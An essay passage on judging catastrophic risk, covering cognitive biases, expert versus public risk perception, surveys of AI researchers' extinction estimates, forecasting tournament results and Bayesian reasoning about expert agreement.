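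People were also far too sure of themselves. When they put the odds at 100 to 1 that they had correctly picked the more common of two causes of death, they were right 73% of the time. When they put the odds at a million to 1 or higher, they were right 90% of the time. So someone who instinctively calls a disaster "a million to one" or certain probably doesn't know the odds that precisely.

Adding detail to a story can make it more convincing even as it makes it less probable. In 1983 Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky reported an experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations that year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although every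 future that fits the second description also fits the first. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

Tversky and Kahneman also tested students with a bet on a die, which was harder to misread than the forecasters' questions. The die had four green faces and two red ones, and the students would win $25 if a sequence they picked turned up somewhere in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer one can't appear unless the shorter one does, so the shorter one is always the better bet. But 65% of the 125 students picked the longer one, probably because its higher share of green made it seem more typical of the die.

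Business students in a 1993 study were willing to pay more for insurance that covered less of their trip. Researchers asked students who were due to travel from the United States to Bangkok what they would pay for insurance against terrorism. On average, one group would pay $17.19 to cover the flight home, another $13.90 to cover the flights both ways, and a third $7.44 to cover the whole trip.

Anyone who has read a detailed scenario of how a new technology destroys civilisation should therefore question her reaction to it. The scenario may still show that the outcome is possible, but each added event makes that exact story less likely. Detailed reassurances have the same weakness, because many things would all have to go right. Yudkowsky's example is an argument that nobody needs to fear a war fought with nanotechnology, because a UN commission will develop the technology first, stop it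 from spreading, and keep it contained until somebody has built a perfect defence.

People can exaggerate a danger without any vivid story, by losing track of where a number came from. In 2016 a research group called the Global Priorities Project put a typical person's chance of being killed by an extinction event at over five times the chance of being killed by a car crash, and *The Atlantic* based an article on the claim. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman, 2016) explains that the claim depended on a 0.1% annual chance of human extinction, taken from a British government review of the economics of climate change. The review had only assumed that figure to work out how much weight to give future generations. The group published a correction after a critic on Tumblr traced the number to its source.

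### How the same person can do both

Peter Sandman, who wrote that account, has spent more than forty years advising organisations on how to alarm the public or calm it down. He thinks a disaster that is both awful and unlikely leaves people with two conflicting thoughts, that they should take precautions and that they shouldn't worry. They tend to fix on one and ignore or dispute the other instead of weighing both.

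In Sandman's view, which thought wins depends mainly on how upsetting the danger is. He compares a hazard that kills 50 anonymous people a year across the country with one that has a 1 in 10 chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 at some point in the next decade. Both have an expected loss of 50 lives a year, but he expects people to put up with the first and refuse to accept the second. (They needn't be making a mistake. The second hazard would destroy a community as well as the people in it.)

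The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for cases in which strong emotion about an outcome keeps people from considering how likely it is. Someone in this state would be about as frightened by a 1 in a million chance as by a 1 in 1,000 chance. Sandman describes something similar in people who aren't frightened at all. They round "extremely unlikely" down to "impossible", so they treat both chances as zero. His evidence comes mostly from his own career, and he points out that he earns his living by changing how people react to risk.

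The gambling experiments help explain when a person moves from one state to the other. Experimenters repeatedly offered people the same choice between a certain loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. People who have just read the odds tend to accept the certain loss. Within five rounds of seeing the results, they tend to prefer the gamble. By then, they have usually seen a few rounds without the loss of 20.

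A recent disaster can lead people who dismissed a danger to exaggerate it. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's button presses into an earlier and a later half. The later half predicted 75% of the final choices and the earlier half only 59%, so what the students had seen last seemed to count for more. Wulff and colleagues found this pattern in the pooled data only where people chose when to stop sampling. A person might then ignore a danger for decades, become frightened when she reads about it or when it strikes, and forget it again after a few quiet years.

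After a disaster, people also exaggerate how foreseeable it was. In a 1995 experiment based on a real court case, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski described a city that had not hired anyone to watch a drawbridge, and asked whether the flood risk had been high enough to require it. Of the people who knew only what the city had known, 24% thought the precaution was necessary. Of those who also learned that a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent. Warning a third group about hindsight made no difference, and 56% of them found the city negligent.

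### Common reasons for dismissing a warning

Outside the laboratory, people who dismiss a disaster usually give a reason. Four reasons come up often, and each has some merit.

"It sounds like science fiction" is a fair complaint about a warning's details. Writers choose events that make a good story, and their stories can influence even people who know they are invented. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a low or high number, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The typical answer was 25% after the lower number and 45% after the higher one. Yudkowsky argues that a whole film could influence people much more than a random number does. He complains that journalists cite the *Terminator* films as if the events in them had already happened. If a warning about AI relies on features that come from a film,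 such as robots that hate people, the sceptic should ask whether any of the argument holds without them.

Complaints about fiction's influence don't weaken arguments that don't rely on fiction. Novelists have written about asteroid strikes, but astronomers don't use novels to estimate how often strikes happen. Disaster films may equally make people too relaxed, since in most of them somebody saves the world.

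"It has never happened" is a stronger argument, because a long record without a disaster does rule out some possibilities. A disaster with a 5% chance of happening each year has less than a 1% chance of not happening for a century. If the annual chance is 1 in 1,000, there is a 90% chance of a century without the disaster, so such a century is very weak evidence against it. The record is even weaker evidence when a technology has existed for only a few years or is changing quickly.

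People often read too much into a quiet record. Yudkowsky cites research on flood plains, where residents refuse flood insurance even when subsidies make it a bargain, and managers treat the worst flood in recent memory as the worst they need to plan for. Dams and levees stop small floods, so people feel safe and take fewer precautions. The occasional large flood can then do so much damage that the yearly average goes up.

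The objection that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms is a claim about priorities. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He accepts that time and money are limited and that somebody has to choose how to spend them, but asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, especially when the same regulators will have to deal with both and decisions made now may limit later choices.

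Researchers could measure whether concern about one risk draws attention away from another, but neither Price's article nor the passages he quotes from the editorial contain such a measurement. If every hour spent on a possible catastrophe were an hour lost to people whom AI is already harming, that might be a good reason to spend the hour differently. But it would not make the catastrophe any less likely, so the sceptic can't use it to defend her estimate of 1 in 1,000.

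The fourth reason is that the people giving the warning are cranks or have something to gain. The *Nature* editorial suggested that talk of all-powerful AI suits technology companies because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The *Washington Post* quoted critics who thought such warnings sounded more like religion than research. If the sceptic is relying on someone's word, that person's motives matter, because they might give the same warning even if there were no danger.

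However, people on both sides usually have motives for their beliefs. Sandman observes that people who already favour strong regulation and dislike consumerism find it convenient to believe that climate change is a grave danger, while people who enjoy their cars and air conditioning find it convenient to doubt it. Managers who want a launch to stay on schedule also have a motive to dislike a warning. The day before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers recommended a delay because of the cold, and a NASA official told them he was appalled.

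Price defends the people who warn about AI partly by listing their credentials, such as the BBC Reith Lectures that the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave in 2021. This is also an argument about the messenger. It is reasonable when the question is whom to trust, but anyone who counts Russell's credentials has to count other people's conflicts of interest too. Neither credentials nor conflicts of interest affect an argument or a measurement that outsiders can check.

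Price thinks dismissive commentators have forgotten the basic safety rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can ignore it. He concludes that people need a much better case to dismiss a catastrophic risk than to investigate it. That seems right about what to investigate, but it doesn't make the risk more probable. Price also grants that if tiny probabilities always counted, people could use the rule to prohibit almost anything by claiming a large enough disaster.

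### Accusing other people of bias

The sceptic can say that the people who disagree with her have read too many vivid stories, seen too many films and spent too long with frightened people. They can reply that she has learned from a small sample, that her friends are calm because she is, and that she can't feel the difference between a thousand deaths and a billion. Both sides may be right about how the other formed its beliefs.

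Yudkowsky warns that knowledge of human error is "dangerous knowledge" for people who apply it only to their opponents, because they can use each new bias they learn about as another excuse to reject arguments they dislike. He cites experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge in which students read arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students worked harder to find flaws in the arguments they disagreed with, and their views became more extreme after reading a balanced set of arguments. Those who knew most about politics were especially prone to this.

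He also warns that every true idea a person finds uncomfortable will seem to fit the pattern of at least one psychological error. He advises finding the factual mistakes in an opponent's case before discussing the opponent's psychology. If there aren't any, he doubts that the psychology matters.

His own survey needs reading with the same care. To explain why more people aren't doing something about a risk to humanity, he lists overconfidence, films with happy endings, the bystander effect and several other failings. The question he is answering begins "If existential risk X is real", so the list is sensible given that assumption but can't support it. If X were not real, the simplest explanation for people's inaction might be that some of them had looked into it and found little to worry about.

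A bias can explain why someone holds a belief without showing that the belief is false. People overestimate how many die by homicide, but homicides do happen. If a bias would have made the sceptic disbelieve the claim whether or not it was true, her disbelief has a likelihood ratio of 1, so she should stop counting it as evidence. She then has one less reason to think the disaster won't happen, but no new reason to think it will.

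## How far apart are experts, skilled forecasters and the public?

The sceptic doubts a danger that worries some specialists, but with nuclear power the public was usually more frightened than the specialists.

The psychologist Paul Slovic has studied that disagreement since the 1970s. For *Rating the Risks* (1979), he, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked three groups of lay people (students, members of the League of Women Voters and members of the Active Club) and one group of experts to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. The list included motorcycles, handguns, surgery and nuclear power. Participants gave the safest item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so 200 meant twenty times as risky.

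The students and the League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30. The club members put it eighth, and the experts thought it much less risky than the lay groups did. But the experts were more worried than the lay groups about X-rays, surgery and swimming. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) describes the same pattern for radiation alone. Most radiation experts rate nuclear power and nuclear waste as less risky than the public does, but they rate medical X-rays and natural radon gas as more risky.

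The experts' scores followed the estimated number of deaths per year so closely that they seem to have treated "risk" as another word for it. Lay people's scores matched those estimates only moderately. One reason is that lay people had disasters in mind. When the researchers asked how much worse a disastrous year would be than an average one, almost 40% of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power, and more than a quarter implied at least 100,000. An assessment of the time, the Reactor Safety Study, had concluded that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and that the odds against it in any year were about 2 million to 1. (Prompt deaths leave out cancers that appear years later, so the two sets of figures may not cover the same thing.)

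Everyone also rated the hazards on nine qualities, such as whether people choose to run the risk and whether they can control it. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of all nine. People saw it as involuntary, unfamiliar, dreaded and likely to kill if anything went wrong. Slovic and his colleagues found that two underlying factors, roughly how much people dread a hazard and how unfamiliar it is, could represent all nine qualities. They could predict the students' and League members' risk scores almost perfectly from ratings of dread and deadliness and the two groups' own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years.

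The experts described nuclear power in much the same terms, but their risk scores were unrelated to any of the nine qualities. So the two sides may have disagreed less about the facts than about what should count as risk, since a person can be right about the death rate and still care whether she chose the danger.

*Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with the public and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and in the later ones the experts also differed from the public in social background, which affects how people judge risk. According to *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002), only one earlier study had tested whether experts were closer to the true death rates.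 They were, but the study had only 15 experts, from a mixture of fields, and compared them with lay people who were easy to recruit. The disagreement about nuclear power is still a useful example, but it is poor evidence for a general law about experts.

### Worried, possible or likely

In surveys, the public is more worried about AI than the people who build it are, at least when the question is about feelings. This is what we would expect if dread and unfamiliarity drive public concern.

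*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) compares 5,410 American adults, surveyed in August 2024, with about a thousand AI experts. Pew asked both groups whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. According to the trade site eWeek, 51% of the public and 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited, while 11% of the public and 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned. The remaining 38% of each group leaned neither way.

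People can be concerned about AI in daily life because of their jobs, their privacy or fake videos, without ever having thought about human extinction. They can also be excited about a technology they think has a 5% chance of ending in disaster. A sceptic who hears that most experts are optimistic about AI has learned very little about how likely those experts think a catastrophe is.

Reports of surveys tend to confuse being worried about a disaster with thinking it is possible or thinking it is likely. Worry is a feeling. Thinking a disaster is possible means giving it a probability above zero, as the sceptic does when she says 1 in 1,000. Thinking it is likely means giving it more than an even chance. Someone who puts a disaster at 5% thinks it is possible but unlikely, and may or may not be worried.

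The public can be more worried than the experts and still give a lower probability. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, surveyed a panel of experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. It asked for the chance that AI would cause an event before the end of 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did at least $100 billion of damage. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median (middle) answer of 35% from the public, 62% from the experts and 70% from the skilled forecasters.

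Pew and the Institute asked different people different questions nearly two years apart, so their results don't show a change of mind. Fifty deaths is also a low threshold compared with the disasters the sceptic has heard about, and a serious failure in a power grid or hospital network could reach it. The experts and forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

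### What AI researchers say about extinction

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field. Its methods *FAQ* lists surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The questions have hardly changed, so the results are fairly easy to compare.

In one question, researchers assume that machines will eventually be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2022 the median researcher gave 5% to "extremely bad".

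That 5% may include outcomes other than human extinction, such as a permanent dictatorship, because the question gave extinction only as an example. Researchers also had to assume that the machines would exist. Someone who thought there was only a 50% chance of that, and no comparable danger without them, would have to halve her answer to get the overall risk.

The 2023 round reached far more people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The survey took place in October 2023, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). AI Impacts asked four different questions about the chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and the median answer to each was at least 5%. The news site DailyAI reported that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers, depending on the question, put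 the chance at 10% or more.

On one of the four questions, half of the researchers saw at least a 1 in 10 chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, but the median researcher thought it would probably not happen. The same researchers agreed much more about everyday worries, with 86% concerned about deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos of people).

The other difficulty is that only 17% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2022 took part, and they may not be representative. If half of them gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 5% or more, that is about 1 in 12 of everyone invited, and the views of the other 83% are unknown. Researchers who worry about AI may be keener to fill in a survey about its future, but those who think their own work might be dangerous may prefer not to answer questions about it. AI Impacts thinks critics underrate how robust its methods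 are, but a larger sample doesn't fix this problem if the same kind of people keep replying.

Even so, well over a thousand published researchers gave answers of 5% or more in 2023, which makes the concern hard to dismiss as the view of a few eccentrics. The sceptic's own figure is fifty times lower than theirs.

### How much the wording matters

When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed educated members of the public about the risk of human extinction, the median answer was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events for comparison. These results don't show how much of the difference came from asking for odds and how much from the examples. Either way, many of these people can't have had a settled estimate.

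A reader of the Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* asked whether specialists' high estimates might also be an artefact of asking for percentages. An employee of the Institute, speaking for himself, replied that the effect was probably smaller for people who had already thought about the subject or often worked with probabilities. The reader agreed, but pointed out that an effect could be much smaller than almost a million-fold and still matter.

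This applies to the sceptic too. If the person who pressed her for a number had asked "what per cent?", she might have said 1% instead of 1 in 1,000, because people seldom use fractions of a per cent in conversation. Her estimate would then have been ten times higher without any new evidence.

Readers also mistake what a number refers to. In 2025 the Institute introduced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it later used for the 2026 questions. It reported that experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but it had asked them what share of the panel would say in 2030 that rapid progress best described events. After criticism, the Institute changed the wording in *Introducing LEAP* to make this clear. An expert could be certain that 23% of the panel will call progress rapid and still think there is almost no chance that it really will be.

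### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to try to find out what people would say after months of argument, rather than after the few minutes' thought they give a survey. It recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, meaning people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions.

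The experts included 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate. The other 15 studied long-run risks to humanity in general. The Institute had approached universities, laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Independent analysts then chose the applicants with the most expertise.

The experts weren't a random sample of their professions. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. People willing to spend a summer debating possible catastrophes may take them more seriously than their colleagues do.

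*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how superforecasters and experts argued over their forecasts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged the teams so that the two groups could argue with each other and forecast again.

Paying people for accuracy was difficult because some outcomes would not be known until 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, since feedback comes slowly and good early signs of long-run outcomes are hard to find. For questions about years after 2030, the Institute used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters, and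 the Institute rewarded those who predicted the others' forecasts best. It also gave prizes for persuasive written arguments.

The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. It counted a population below 5,000 as extinction. These were the median estimates for 2100:

| | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
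| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The figures for AI match those in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. It describes them as what each group estimated "on average", but they are medians, so a few very high estimates could not have pulled them up.

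In percentage points, experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports. But on extinction, the experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. Judged by these ratios, the disagreement hardly seems to be about AI in particular. People who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that many had a general view of how fragile the world is and applied it to each danger.

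The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 4% from nuclear war and 2.13% from AI, according to a summary the Institute wrote with Rose Hadshar. But they thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause human extinction. The Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both groups considered biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear war to cause a catastrophe or extinction. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens at about 0.01%. The Institute asked about engineered and natural pathogens in a separate survey because it worried that a long public discussion might give someone harmful ideas.

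The strict definition of extinction may have lowered the figures for AI. Several teams argued that an AI that had defeated humanity would have little reason to hunt down the last few thousand people in deserts and jungles. A forecaster could agree and still think humanity might permanently lose control of its future, which would be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition.

Forecasts that members of the public post online are close to those of the tournament's experts on AI but to those of its superforecasters on nuclear war, so they don't settle which group is right. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2023) collects the results from a set of questions that had attracted thousands of predictions by September of that year. The forecast chance of near-extinction by 2100 was 3.39% for AI and 0.06% for nuclear war. "Near-extinction" here means a fall of at least 95% in the population,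 which is less severe than the tournament's threshold of fewer than 5,000 survivors.

After the tournament, the Institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers. Both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters thought AI was very unlikely to cause extinction, but they still thought the risk deserved more attention than it was getting.

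### Why months of argument changed so little

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. This was true even among the most active participants, and even though the Institute paid people to be persuasive.

Some of the reasons were mundane. Participants said afterwards that they were tired by the time the two sides met, that the forum no longer required them to post, and that slow exchanges of written comments were a bad way to resolve anything. One superforecaster who was worried about AI thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions. He found that many of the others saw recent progress in AI as more of the hype that had led to disappointment before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he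 disagreed. He had some success with one person, who couldn't see how a machine could ever understand cause and effect, by pointing him to research on that question.

Of the 163 participants who answered the question about extinction by AI, seven gave a probability of exactly zero. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence could change that estimate, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero. But these participants may have meant only that the chance was too small to bother writing down.

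Part of the disagreement was about timing. In the survey after the tournament, the Institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined roughly as AI that can cheaply replace human labour of every kind, arrives by 2070. The table compares their answers with the forecasts that the same people had made in the tournament without that assumption:

| Extinction | Experts | Superforecasters |
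|---|---|---|
| By 2100, caused by AI, no assumption about AGI | 2% | 0.225% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 7% | 3% |

The experts' figure is nine times the superforecasters' in the first row and just over twice theirs in the last. Fewer than 25 experts answered these questions, so the exact ratios are unreliable. Still, the superforecasters often seem to have meant "not this century" when a reader might have understood "never".

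The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed even more sharply. It called this an adversarial collaboration, meaning a study that opponents design and carry out together. The concerned side, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical side, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change somebody's mind, and wanted ones that could be settled by 2030.

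Cruxes of that kind are harder to find than one might expect, and Bayes' rule shows why. The concerned side's odds were about 208 times the sceptics'. Suppose that by 2030 something happens that both sides agree is 100 times more probable if the danger is real. The concerned side would go from 20% to 96%, and the sceptics from 0.12% to about 11%. Their odds would still be 208 times apart, because both sides would have multiplied theirs by 100. To close that gap, the sceptics would have to consider the evidence stronger than the concerned side does.

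Ezra Karger, an economist who worked on these studies, told 80,000 Hours that the disagreement stems from broad differences in outlook. Sceptics tend to expect gradual change, while the concerned expect it to come in jumps. The two sides also disagree about whether people will manage to coordinate and regulate the technology, and the sceptics think the world is generally more resilient. Both sides put the chance that someone would build powerful AI by 2100 at around 90%. Even the sceptics saw a 30% chance of a catastrophic outcome over a thousand years.

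Karger's explanation fits the tournament's results, in which people who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for others. It is also rather discouraging for anyone who hoped that a decisive fact about AI would settle the matter. People's sense of how well humanity copes with shocks comes from a lifetime of reading history and news, and a few months of online discussion is unlikely to change it unless the discussion is very good.

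### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute gave experts on its 2026 panel two descriptions of the world in 2030. In one, AI has progressed slowly and is still a capable assistant to human workers. In the other, it has progressed rapidly and can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts then estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years.

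| Catastrophe caused by AI | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These medians depend on the scenario, so they are not the experts' overall estimates of the risk. Someone who was sure that progress would be rapid could use the right-hand column directly. The definition of catastrophe also includes outcomes far less severe than extinction, so comparing the 10% with the 3% from the 2022 tournament doesn't show that the risk has tripled.

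The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI in the rapid scenario, and about 30% in the slow one. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress was more dangerous because it would leave governments and everyone else less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten people into taking precautions. Karger described much the same disagreement about coordination and resilience.

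### Who has been right so far

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have known answers, and the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Most of the surprises on AI were in the same direction. Participants had estimated how likely AI systems were to reach various scores on three standard tests, and how soon one would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

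| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, we could multiply their ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the same rapid improvement in AI models lay behind all four, so the evidence must favour the experts' view by a good deal less.

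On climate technology, the same expectation of fast change made both groups too optimistic. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. These were largely different experts from the ones who forecast AI, but it seems that people who know a technology well tend to expect fast progress, and that in AI this happened to be right.

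Over all 38 questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly, and a rule like "no change" does especially well on such questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, enough to do slightly better than predicting no change but not better than extending the trend.

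The Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of any of the long-run risks, so the sceptic can't appeal to a shared view among the most accurate forecasters. The people who best predicted other participants' answers did give lower estimates of catastrophe, but predicting answers is a different skill from predicting what will happen in 2100. The superforecasters were better at it mainly because they were better at predicting each other, and they are a fairly small group who have often discussed forecasts together.

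The results weaken one common argument for siding with the superforecasters, which is that they have a better record. They earned that record mostly on questions about the next two years or less, and they had no advantage over specialists on these somewhat longer-term ones. The results don't strongly favour the experts either. The experts were less wrong about how fast AI would improve, but the risk of extinction also depends on what happens after that. The superforecasters had put the risk of extinction by 2100 at only 1% even if AGI arrived by 2070.

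The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts put the chance at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%. The answers will let the Institute test whether people who forecast well over five to eight years differ in their long-run views from people who forecast badly. The forecasts of extinction by 2030 won't help, because almost everyone in the tournament expected humanity to survive at least until then.

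## How much should expert concern change a sceptic's mind?

The tournament did not identify a group of forecasters whose numbers the sceptic could adopt as her own. Deference means adopting someone's probability estimate because of who they are, without judging the argument oneself. The sceptic can learn from specialists without deferring to them by treating their alarm as evidence, much as a doctor treats a test result.

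Suppose that half of all specialists would be alarmed if the danger were real, and a tenth would be alarmed even if it were not. The alarm of one specialist, picked at random, then has a likelihood ratio of 5. If the sceptic starts with an estimate of 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999, this alarm raises her odds to 5 to 999, or about 0.5%. If three specialists had become alarmed independently, she could multiply her starting odds by 5 three times, which gives 125 to 999, or about 11%. But if two of them were only repeating the third, their alarm adds no evidence, and her estimate should stay at about 0.5%.

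A half and a tenth are invented figures. She will never know the real ones, but she can look for signs that they are close together. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines someone sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while a stranger describes the make and colour of each passing car. The listener has some reason to believe the stranger until he opens his eyes and sees that the stranger is blindfolded. The stranger would have said the same things whatever drove past, so his reports have a likelihood ratio of 1.

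### Ten experts or one

Goldman works out how much a second expert adds once the first has spoken:

ratio for both = ratio for the first × (chance that the second agrees if the claim is true ÷ chance that the second agrees if it is false)

A guru's devoted follower agrees with him 100% of the time, whether the guru is right or wrong, so the follower's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of a follower who agrees only 80% or 40% of the time, if he is equally likely to agree when the guru is right and when he is wrong. Even a reliable follower may add nothing. Anyone who always copies a guru who is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times in ten, but hearing from both is no better than hearing from one.

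The sceptic needs to know whether the second expert would have noticed a mistake by the first. The second expert might have run his own experiment, or looked for objections to the first expert's reasons that the first had missed, and found that none worked. Goldman thinks a layperson may often expect this of scientists, who criticise each other's work, but that numbers alone do not show it. Even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not advise a layperson to side with the creationists, because he assumes that creationists depend more on their leaders.

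The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we should treat experts as independent unless we have a reason not to. Goldman disagreed, because people who work on the same subject have very often learned from the same person.

The sceptic can partly check whether the specialists reached their views independently. She can ask each one where he first met the argument and which objection troubled him most. If all three read the same book or studied with its author, and none can name a serious objection, their agreement probably counts for little more than one opinion. A shared funder matters if it supports only people who reach a certain conclusion, since anyone who reached a different one would have had to find other work. Usually the specialists' views will be partly independent. If the first specialist's agreement has a likelihood ratio of 5, the second's 2 and the third's 1.5, the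 three together have a ratio of 15, which raises an estimate of 0.1% to about 1.5%.

Agreement among experts can count for more than a single opinion even when they all rely on the same argument. If fifty mathematicians check one proof, any of them could find an error, so their agreement is strong evidence that the proof is correct. An argument about an unprecedented disaster has fewer steps that anyone can check so strictly, so agreement about it is weaker evidence.

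*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that counting experts is a poor substitute for evidence when they all have the same human biases. A shared bias can lead them all to the same mistake. But the experts who dismiss the danger have these biases too, so the objection is no reason to prefer their view.

### Who joins and who gets heard

The specialists we hear from are not usually chosen at random. Suppose there are 1,000 specialists, and each has a 5% chance of being alarmed if the danger is real and a 1% chance if it is not. If one chosen at random were alarmed, the ratio would again be 5. But a journalist who goes looking for an alarmed specialist will almost certainly find one even if there is no danger, because the chance that at least one of the 1,000 is alarmed is still above 99.99%, assuming they make up their minds independently. So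 the news that "an expert is alarmed" has a ratio of almost exactly 1.

The sceptic would do better to choose her specialists before she knows what they think, and to count the calm ones as well as the alarmed. In the earlier example, half of specialists would be alarmed by a real danger and a tenth by an unreal one, so 50% would be calm if the danger were real and 90% if it were not. Each calm specialist therefore multiplies the odds that the danger is real by about 0.56, and three would slightly outweigh one alarmed one. Calm specialists count only if they have looked into the matter, because a researcher who has never thought about extinction is in the same position as the man in the blindfold.

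Expert concern can also reflect who chooses to enter a field. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that many researchers went into AI because they believed it could change the world, and that anyone who believes this can reasonably fear it will change the world for the worse. They describe the AI safety community as an echo chamber where giving a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment. They also suspect that worry about existential risk draws people into forecasting. If someone took up the subject because they were already alarmed, their alarm now mostly reflects why they chose it rather than how large the risk is.

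Selection can also lower the number of alarmed specialists, since people who think a technology is dangerous may refuse to help build it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they find these less persuasive and leave them out. In their view, only the people who want to restrict AI have to defend their numbers.

A specialist's concern can be more informative if he joined the field expecting no trouble and became alarmed later, because his alarm can't be the reason he joined. The sceptic should ask what changed the specialist's mind, since it may have been friendships with worried people rather than evidence.

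### Money and costly statements

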